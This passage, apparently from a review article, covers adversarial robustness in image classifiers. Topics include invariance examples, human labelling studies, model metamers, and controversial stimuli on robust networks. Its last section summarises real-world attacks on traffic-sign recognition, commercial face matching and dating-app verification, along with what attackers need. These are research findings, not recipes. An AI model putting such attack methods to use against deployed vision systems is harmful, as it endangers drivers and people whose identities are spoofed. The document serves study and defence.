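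L2 distance does not depend on where in the image the differences are. In an image of the usual ImageNet size, a distance of 19 is enough to change every colour value by 0.5 in a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, roughly 1% of the area. The same distance spread evenly over the whole image changes each value by about 0.05.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if, measured from any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of a different class. Otherwise the distance is misaligned. They then define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image $x$ with true label $y$:

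$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the image and $\bot$ is the "garbage" label. Let $x_2$ be the nearest image of another class, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, there is also an image $x_1$ that still belongs to the original class but lies further away than $x_2$. A defender who wants constant predictions within a radius $\varepsilon$ then has two options:

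- With a radius smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains no image of another class, but $x_1$ lies outside it. The classifier may still change its answer there, which would be a sensitivity failure.
- With a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains $x_2$. A classifier that keeps its prediction throughout the ball mislabels $x_2$, which is an invariance failure.

The small radius allows an error but does not guarantee one, since a classifier might label $x_1$ correctly for other reasons. The large radius makes an error certain if the defence succeeds. A separate radius for each image does not solve the problem, because $x_1$ lies outside even the largest safe ball.

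An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, someone could store one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. Alignment guarantees that the closest example is from the correct class, so ten stored images would be enough to classify every digit correctly. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise, and this distance would be aligned.

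The proof applies to exact alignment over all images. It doesn't show that all similarity measures are equally bad, and one closer to human judgement could still reduce both kinds of error.

### What people saw in altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST because it was the only image dataset that had classifiers robust at large radii. They wrote a program to search for small changes that turn one digit into another. The program does not use any classifier, so they could test every classifier on the same images.

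For the L0 norm, the program works as follows:

1. Take all training images with a different label and produce rotated, shifted, sheared and resized versions of them.
2. Find the version that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the original, and use a generative network to select the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

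The last two steps remove unnecessary changes and halve the number of altered pixels on average. For the L-infinity norm, the program chooses a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, and blends the original towards that digit as far as the limit allows.

The program produced 100 images for each norm and limit. One of the researchers also made 50 by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

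| Type of change | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels | Program | 55% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The labellers were reliable on unmodified digits. They agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 test images, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two.

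Some of the success rates may be slightly too high. For the L0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues list 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 instead of 100. The text of the 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18. It also gives 14 successes for the program's L-infinity attack at 0.3, but the table in that version gives 21. The higher figures may count every image for which the new label was the most common answer, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it.

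Tramèr and colleagues then tested several classifiers on the successful images. The table compares results on the program's L-infinity images with ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces each pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
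|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks at 0.3 never agreed with people on the new digit. But only 21 images changed label at 0.3, so each image accounts for almost five percentage points. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used as the baseline. The 2019 version used a different one, which agreed with people on none of the L-infinity images at 0.3, the same as most of the robust classifiers. On the L0 images, it agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less often than two of the robust classifiers.

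Tramèr and colleagues got better evidence of cause and effect by training networks of the same design with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4. As the training limit rose, the networks became more robust to ordinary attacks but agreed less often with people on the images that had changed class. The pattern was the same for the L0 images with networks trained against L1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute differences.

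### A certificate for the wrong label

Certified classifiers have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that radius, including those that had not fooled people, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of them, and on only 12% of the 50 handmade images. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the program's images, but its results section gives 63%.)

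These figures follow almost entirely from the human results. People changed their answer on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so any network that always kept the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%, respectively. The certified network behaved almost exactly as its proof guaranteed. The mistake was assuming that every image within a distance of 0.4 still shows the original digit.

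Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so one misclassified image in a ball counts against a classifier. This holds even if the image is not typical of the ball, as with the handmade images, whose maker was trying to change the digit. If 87% of digits have a certificate and 88% have a class-changing image within the same radius, at least 75% have both. For each of those digits, the certificate guarantees an error. By this estimate, the network's worst-case accuracy against human labels is at most 25%, though the figure is rough because the sample was only 50 digits.

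Someone could object that these images still contain the original digit. If the original is pure black and white, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 leaves white pixels at 0.6 or above and black pixels at 0.4 or below, so a program could recover the original exactly by comparing each pixel with 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example of a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people but become identical after this step.

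The classifier does use the evidence in the pixels, but not in the way people do. This is still an error in a system that is supposed to classify digits as people would.

### How a classifier can be too robust and still score well

A classifier can miss real changes of class and still do well on a test set, partly because the test set contains few images that would expose the problem. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so two digits of different classes may never be within 0.4 of each other. A network's prediction can then stay constant around every training image without contradicting any label.

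A robust classifier must also perform well on new images, so the images must contain features that predict the class and survive large changes, even though people do not use them. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects this number, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

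They illustrate the idea with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1, and three types of feature:

- $x_1$ is always half the true class, so it is either +0.5 or −0.5. Its sign defines the correct answer.
- $x_2$ is +1 or −1 and matches the true class with probability $(1 + 1/k)/2$.
- The other $d$ features are noisy, and each is only weakly related to the class.

The number $k$ describes how varied the images are. It is large for the full range of possible images. If $k$ is 100, $x_2$ is right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A dataset that leaves out unusual images has a $k$ close to 1. If $k$ is 1.1, $x_2$ is right about 95.5% of the time.

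Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. This is enough to reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not that of $x_2$. A classifier that uses $x_1$, the correct feature, therefore fails on every example, while one that uses only $x_2$ keeps its accuracy of about 95.5%. Training for robustness at this radius thus produces a classifier that relies on $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, so changing the sign of $x_1$ changes the true class but not the prediction.

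The same task also produces the opposite failure. Tramèr and colleagues assume that a few training labels are wrong, which stops an ordinary classifier from relying on $x_1$ alone. The most accurate classifier for such data also gives some weight to the many weak features. A small change to each weak feature, proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, can then change the classifier's prediction.

According to this model, an overly robust classifier should do well on test images from the same restricted collection as the training images, but fail on changes that the collection leaves out. Robustness at large radii should also be harder to achieve when the training images are more varied. Tramèr and colleagues observed this when they rotated and shifted the digits during training.

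### Do the standard radii contain images of other classes?

For photographs, the main uncertainty is whether an image's true class can change within the radii in common use. Tramèr and colleagues could not repeat their experiment on photographs because no classifier was robust enough at large radii. But they cited earlier CIFAR-10 studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Some defences had already aimed for robustness at 32/255.

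Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, agree that many CIFAR-10 images change class at 32/255 and that some start to do so at 16/255. They observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, so a single limit is stricter for some images than for others. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to conflicting labels, such as an altered frog that looks partly like a deer but keeps the label "frog". Conflicting labels may explain part of the drop, but training against larger changes is also harder when the labels are correct.

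Addepalli and colleagues consider changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible and assume that they never alter the class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled these altered images.

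The estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their label assumes that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which would make their average accuracy on the whole set 90.5%. But people also make mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images. The three human raters were right on about 64% of the altered images they labelled, and Bartoldson and colleagues put this 25% below the raters' accuracy on the originals. That accuracy was about 89% if they mean 25 percentage points, or 85% if they mean a relative drop. The attack itself would then account for only about six of the ten points of error.

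Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which an image was valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. They classed 39% of these as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. These images, about 280 or just under 3% of the test set, had apparently become a different class. The rest showed no clear object, so they do not count as invariance examples.

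On the deceptive images, the network's prediction changed when people's labels did. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the new prediction was arguably right. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the original label on these images, even though most of the raters chose a different one. The deceptive images are therefore evidence that the standard radius is sometimes too large, but not that this particular network is too invariant. Testing whether it is too invariant would require searching around the 7,371 images on which its prediction did not change.

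Training can create the same conflict. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a dog, or something between the two, after the weaker attack used in training. The network still has to learn to label it "horse". The researchers present this result as preliminary and do not estimate how many training images are affected.

Other human checks at 8/255 are less systematic. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing two altered CIFAR-100 images to a lecture audience, who mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked network had. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and a short list of possible answers, and Fort was defending his own method. The survey instructions in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and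 Robust Accuracy* (2025) use an image altered by 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed one. This also conflicts with the view that such changes are invisible, though people can notice a change without seeing a different class.

Part of the disagreement may come from researchers attacking different kinds of networks. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class, whereas attacks on normal networks mostly leave the image's appearance unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), altered images influenced the choices of people who had limited time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their robust network could mislead people with no time limit. As networks become more robust, an attack may have to make more meaningful changes to an image to fool them, so a radius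 that seemed safe for older networks may no longer be safe.

### Are smaller radii safe?

The robust ImageNet networks in the blind-spot measurements used a limit of 4/255, which means no pixel value can change by more than 1.6% of its range. A defender of this limit can reply that such changes are too small to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple. The L2 example does not refute this, because replacing an object requires much larger changes to individual pixels.

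*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives some support for preferring a small limit. In its example, an attack with a limit of 16/255 changed a photograph of a bobsled by erasing the curbs beside the track and adding faint shapes to the white background. The researchers concluded that 16/255 is probably too large for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. None of these human checks tests whether people see a different class in ImageNet photographs after L-infinity changes of 4/255, but it seems unlikely that many would.

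Even if 4/255 never changes a class, training at that radius could still make a network less sensitive to larger changes. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended networks. The 0.1 limit was conservative, since people changed their answer on only about a quarter of the images or fewer at a limit of 0.3.

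They also found that the excessive invariance extended beyond the training radius, but the robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, and it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance examples at 0.3 and above. A small training radius therefore prevents a direct conflict between labels within that radius, but the network may still fail to respond to a change of class beyond it.

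It is uncertain whether the MNIST result applies to ImageNet. Digits have an unusually simple structure, and in the ImageNet measurements, adversarial training clearly increased under-sensitivity only in ResNet-50, not in DeiT-S. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from Engstrom and colleagues (2019), who found that in robust networks it is harder to find two images of different classes that produce nearly the same class scores. The two results are compatible because two images can receive the same prediction with quite different scores. But blind spots require high confidence as well as the same prediction, so the finding by Engstrom and colleagues is a reason to doubt that robustness always makes them worse. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave the model's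 label the same.

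## Do robust classifiers divide images into categories as people do?

Several experiments suggest that adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes a network insensitive to real changes of class. Other experiments on similar networks found large differences from people's classifications. The results differ largely because the researchers chose their test images differently. Some started from image changes that a network is sensitive to, and others from changes that it is insensitive to. The most recent study searched for images that two robust networks classify differently.

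### Changes that also affect people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether image changes that fool a network also fool people. They used a normally trained ResNet50 and three adversarially trained versions with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. They ran a PGD attack on each network to alter photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab. People recruited online then saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

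Most of the results concern changes with an L2 size of up to 30. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a change of 30 moves each colour value by about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People still recognise objects under random noise of size 30.

When the attack used the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category, close to the 89% expected if the pictures had been illegible and people had guessed among the nine options. But the pictures seem to have remained legible, because when the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Attacks on the normal network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category up to the same limit.

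People and the robust network matched only partly. People needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained copy of the network did to produce the same effect. Targeted changes also had significantly weaker effects when they came from networks trained with L-infinity limits, the type used for the robust ImageNet networks in the blind-spot measurements.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found a similar contrast in models that predict brain activity from images. Small changes designed to alter one standard model's predictions often had little effect on other models, whereas changes designed on robust models also affected other models and altered the picture in meaningful ways. This support is indirect because they compared models' predictions and did not record brain responses to the altered images.

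Both studies start from changes that a network responds to, so they cannot reveal the changes it ignores. Suppose a network distinguished birds from dogs by the beak alone. A successful attack would have to alter the beak, and people would notice that too. But if someone replaced the rest of the bird with a dog, the network would still answer "bird". It would do well in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues despite being severely under-sensitive.

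### Different features, same prediction

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked more directly at what a network ignores. Like Sabour and colleagues, they altered one photograph so that its activations matched those of a second, unrelated one, but at first they did not limit the size of the change. They matched the activations of the last layer before the class scores, and they call these activations the image's representation.

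Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to make a network's representation of it match that of a second, target photograph. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the representations became nearly identical, but the altered picture still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained one, the altered picture came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class that the network had never seen in training. When the researchers limited the size of the change, they could closely match the target's representation in the robust network only when the limit was far larger than the training radius.

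This seems to contradict the finding that a robust ResNet-50 can remain confident in "goose" while a picture turns into a terrier. But the two results concern different parts of the network. The final layer calculates the class scores $z$ from the representation $R(x)$ as a set of weighted sums:

$$z = W R(x) + b$$

Here $W$ contains the weights and $b$ adds a constant to each score. In a ResNet-50, $R(x)$ has 2,048 numbers. Two images have the same representation only if all of these numbers are equal, but they get the same prediction if the same class scores highest for both.

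For example, suppose that a representation has only two numbers, which are the scores for "goose" and "terrier". The representations (8, 0) and (20, 12) are about 17 units apart. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and "goose" leads by 8 in both cases, so the network classifies both images as a goose with a confidence of 0.9997. A robust network's hidden features can therefore differ in many ways between a goose and a terrier even when the network gives both the same answer.

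### Model metamers

The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for neural networks as follows:

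1. Give the network a photograph and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces almost the same activations at that layer.
4. Keep the result only if the match is much closer than chance and the network assigns both images to the same class.

Each layer works only with the output of earlier ones, so activations that match at the chosen layer also match at every later layer. If the network ignores the same things people do, people should recognise the new image as the same kind of object. Feather and colleagues asked people to assign each image to one of 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

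They first tested ten normally trained image networks. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs, so people recognised them easily. People did worse with metamers from later layers and were close to guessing at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as reliably as the photographs. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier for people to recognise overall.

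Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every image network Feather and colleagues tried it on. Training with random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit came from the worst-case search, not just from noisier training images. But people still did not fully recognise the metamers from late layers of any network. The results also look better than they are because people chose from 16 options, and even a badly distorted picture may contain enough clues to pick the right one.

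Feather and colleagues explain why a robust network can still have metamers (images it treats as equivalent to a given photograph) that people don't recognise. To be robust, the network must assign every image that people cannot distinguish from the photograph to the photograph's class. For its metamers to be recognisable, people must assign all of them to that class. A network can meet the first condition by assigning more images to the class, but this does not help it meet the second.

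Their measurements fit this explanation. Among 26 image networks, robustness correlated with how well people recognised their metamers (0.73), but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, were about equally robust, even to attacks that match the activations of another image. Yet people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

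A metamer preserves all the activations at a layer, while a blind spot only has to preserve the confidence in one class, so a network could have recognisable metamers and still have blind spots. A metamer that looks like noise is not a blind spot, because people do not place it in another class.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. People and other networks largely failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. People might have their own peculiarities, but nobody can currently make metamers for an individual's visual system to test this. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, since adversarial training and some design changes reduced them considerably in networks.

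Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, used this observation to make more recognisable metamers. Their program adjusts an image for ten steps to match one network's activations, then does the same for the next network, cycling through them for 40,000 steps. Because the image has to match several networks, it is less likely to depend on what only one of them ignores. Other networks recognised about 42% of the metamers from late layers, compared with less than 20% in most of the group's earlier experiments. Sets of convolutional networks worked best, whether or not they were adversarially trained.

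However, recognition was tested with about 25 other networks, not people. Networks are a plausible substitute, given the earlier correlation between human and network recognition, but they may be a poor one for some images. Groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often failed to recognise. Combining networks also makes images that exploit a single network's peculiarities less likely to appear, but it does not change what each network ignores.

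Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, found a mismatch in the early layers instead. They altered photographs along directions defined by the features of a robust ResNet50, adjusting the size of each change according to whether participants could tell the altered picture from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in late-layer ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as weaker alignment in the early layers. This does not contradict the work on metamers. Kamao and colleagues found differences that the network responds to but people tend to miss, whereas late-layer metamers differ from their photographs in ways that people notice but the network does not respond to. Their participants also compared how images looked rather than categorizing them.

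### Images that divide robust networks

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models place in different classes. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed showing such images to people. Each person's answer can agree with at most one of the models, so it must count against at least one of them. Whoever creates the images does not need to know the correct label in advance.

In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when an adversarially trained network and a normal one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. The images used to compare two robust networks were often unrecognisable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching for images only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

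They used four robust ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had undergone adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. For each pair of networks, the researchers chose two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and assigned one to each network. They then looked for a picture that minimises

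$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the first network's confidence that picture $x$ shows class $A$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the second network's confidence that it shows class $B$. The sum is small only when both networks are confident in their different answers.

An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES ran the search by adjusting 130 numbers, 128 for the generator's random input and two for the mixture of the two classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and shifted the search towards the more successful ones. It needs only the networks' outputs, not their gradients. Reznik and colleagues used six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, and obtained three images for each combination, or 1,008 in total.

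Sixty participants each judged 168 of these images, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two classes used to make it and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual participants' choices.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
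| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with two of the other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Other individual participants | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

In the first two rows, the robust networks' predictions were no better than chance. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

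### Which comparison is fair?

The design of the first comparison keeps the networks' average agreement with people low. One network labels an image "lion", the other labels it "race car", and the participant has to choose one of the two, so every answer agrees with exactly one network. Each pair's two agreement rates therefore add up to 100%, and the average for the four networks has to be 50%. Four networks that differed from people on only one image in a thousand would get the same average, because the search would select exactly those images.

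One network could still have scored high. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with as much variation between participants as in the real data, and that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The other three networks would then have had to average about 38%. The real result therefore shows that no network is much closer to people than the others, but it does not measure how far all four are from people.

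The 17 other networks provide a fairer measure. They came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and Reznik and colleagues excluded any that were closely related to the four used to make the images. Nobody had selected the images for these networks' mistakes, so their average agreement could have been anywhere between 0 and 100%. Comparing them with individual participants is also fairer than comparing them with a majority vote, which evens out one person's odd choices. The networks agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0 points).

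Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference on ordinary photographs. The search selected images on which robust networks disagree, without also selecting for disagreement among people, and the 17 other networks may share some of the same weaknesses because their training was similar. The 14-point gap therefore applies to a deliberately difficult set of images and is not an estimate of how often robust classifiers disagree with people in general.

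Across the 17 networks, agreement with people had no statistically significant correlation with robustness (measured as accuracy under attack), ordinary accuracy or network size. A moderate relationship could have gone undetected with so few networks.

Reznik and colleagues note several limits to their findings. They tested only networks designed to withstand L-infinity changes of 4/255, and other forms of robustness might give different results. They used existing networks that differed in training method, data and architecture, so they could not attribute differences in agreement to any one of these. They had only one trained copy of each network, so they could not tell whether a result was typical of its design. They searched for images that expose each network's peculiarities but could not do the same for individual people.

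The study also did not include normally trained networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training increased or decreased agreement with people. It also does not show that the networks failed at what they were trained to do, because the generated images were not restricted to small neighbourhoods of real photographs. An image that people call a lion and a robust network confidently classifies as a race car resembles a blind spot, but Reznik and colleagues did not test whether a path of high confidence connects it to a real photograph of a race car.

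## What harm can blind spots do in vision systems in use?

A misclassified image can cause harm when a person or machine acts on the result. If a system does not react when the true class changes, an attacker can disguise one thing as another, the system can miss a real change in the scene, or it can give a wrong answer so confidently that nobody checks it.

Few studies of vision systems in use look specifically for blind spots. Most test whether a system gives an answer that people would call wrong, usually without checking whether a high-confidence path leads from the picture to a genuine example of the predicted class. Some of the attacks they test rely on over-sensitivity rather than blind spots. The results still show how a confident error can lead to an action, and what an attacker needs to cause such an error.

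### Disguising one thing as another

Traffic signs are the clearest case. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art but that software detects as a particular sign. Of their 121 participants, 21% saw a real sign in such pictures, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The researchers then drove two commercial cars past the patterns, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign.

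Another of their tests comes close to measuring under-sensitivity. They generated stop-sign patterns that each lacked one feature of a real sign. Without the word "STOP", people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the images, but the detector reported one in 82%. The generator must have changed more than the word, since people recognised only 37% of the images meant to lack only the sign's pattern.

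A false sign can also affect how a car drives. In a simulated driving system, the car stopped for the disguised stop sign in all ten trials. Patterns from earlier studies caused no stops, mainly because the software detected them too late.

### Failing to report a real change

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could make four commercial car models miss stop signs and speed limit signs. They used three published sticker designs meant to hide signs from detectors. Of 30 combinations of sign, design, source model (the model a design was made for) and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign every time. The papers that introduced the designs had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than the source model.

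The stickers caused these failures, so the failures are not naturally occurring blind spots. The software fails in both ways, as normally trained networks do on the images that Level Set Traversal (LST) finds. It reacts too much to the sticker and too little to the sign's appearance on the empty road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the low success rate partly to the cars' memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they passed its position, even if they had detected it for only one second. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once.

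For example, suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker with a 90% chance of working each time hides the sign on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of drives. A false sign with a 10% chance of working each time appears on $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of drives. Successive camera images are not independent, so the actual gap may be smaller. Memory also cannot explain the whole result, because the car that missed the stop signs has this memory, and the stickers never fooled the one car without it.

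### Passing a confidence threshold

Many systems accept a prediction automatically if its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. This works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Suppose a model misclassifies 500 pictures, 400 of them with a confidence below 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 sends those 400 to a reviewer, and a higher one would probably catch more. But even a threshold of 0.98 would miss an error from a blind spot if its confidence were 0.99.

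For any threshold above 0.5, the pictures that the system accepts as "goose" without review are exactly the superlevel set of "goose" at that threshold. Any picture in this set that people would place in another class is an unchecked error. A large high-confidence region can therefore be worse than a similar number of ordinary errors. It gives an attacker more pictures to choose from, and it may allow a picture to keep its high confidence when the lighting or camera angle changes. The risk also depends on how often ordinary photographs fall in the parts of the region that people would label differently, which may be almost never.

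Raising the threshold does not always help. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was more confident, on average, on pictures along the lines from source photographs to its blind spots than on the photographs. With a threshold between the two averages, a system could send many genuine photographs to a reviewer and accept many of the pictures on the lines.

The threshold a commercial face recognition service uses to accept a match can fail. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated faces that differed from a target person in an attribute such as gender, and submitted them to Amazon's CompareFaces. At the default threshold of 0.8, the service accepted up to 93.87% of them as the same person on FairFace, a demographically balanced set of photographs. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it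 still accepted up to 13.70%. Amazon's software, not people, judged whether the generated faces had the intended gender.

The researchers also made false profile pictures from their own selfies and used them to get verification badges on dating apps, including Bumble and Badoo. The apps gave the badges after live checks that compared the false pictures with the researchers' real faces.

Geometry helps to explain why such faces exist. The software turns each photograph into a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and it accepts two photographs as the same person if the angle between them is small enough. Many systems allow up to 70 degrees (a cosine of 0.342). Kim and colleagues show that projecting a random direction in $d$ dimensions onto a $k$-dimensional subspace gives an expected squared cosine of $k/d$ between the direction and its projection. With $d = 512$ and $k = 100$,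 the typical cosine is about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees, which is within the 70-degree limit. If faces that share an attribute fill such a subspace, as the experiments suggest, almost any target has a match among them.

A stricter limit makes a match harder to find. Reaching a cosine of $\tau$ requires $k$ to be at least about $d\tau^2$, so doubling $\tau$ quadruples the number of dimensions needed. But in an existing system, a stricter limit also rejects many genuine users. Kim and colleagues trained a prototype with a stricter limit from the start, which reduced the attack's success by more than 80%.

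Confidence thresholds, which send low-confidence predictions to a person, are more useful against some attacks than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, designed a faint noise pattern that reduced one tissue-classification model's accuracy to 12.27%. The pattern tended to spread the model's confidence across the wrong classes instead of concentrating it in one, so a threshold would probably catch many of these errors.

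### What an attacker needs

LST needs the model's gradients at every step, which companies that keep their models private do not provide. An attacker can instead submit many images and learn from the scores the model returns. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used about 10,000 queries to the ArcFace model to design a printed forehead patch that interferes with recognition. In physical tests, the patch also fooled FaceNet, a model they had not queried.

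Kim and colleagues needed only 100 queries per target, not counting up to 10,000 one-off comparisons beforehand. They also ran their own face model. When they sent no queries to Amazon's service before the attack, their success rate at the 0.8 threshold ranged from zero to 63%, depending on the photographs and the attribute. A service can make such attacks harder by withholding its scores or adding noise to them, though noise may reduce its accuracy.

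An attacker can also design the attack on a similar public model and hope it transfers. In simulation, Ma and colleagues' stop-sign patterns worked 82% of the time on the public detector used to make them and between 42% and 100% of the time on seven others. An older attack that adjusts individual pixels worked 98.6% of the time on its source model but at most 20.4% of the time on the others.

LST images for normally trained networks also depend on fine pixel adjustments, and Feather and colleagues found that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Both findings suggest LST images would transfer poorly to other networks, but none of these studies tested this, or whether the images still work after being printed and photographed.

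### From research models to commercial systems

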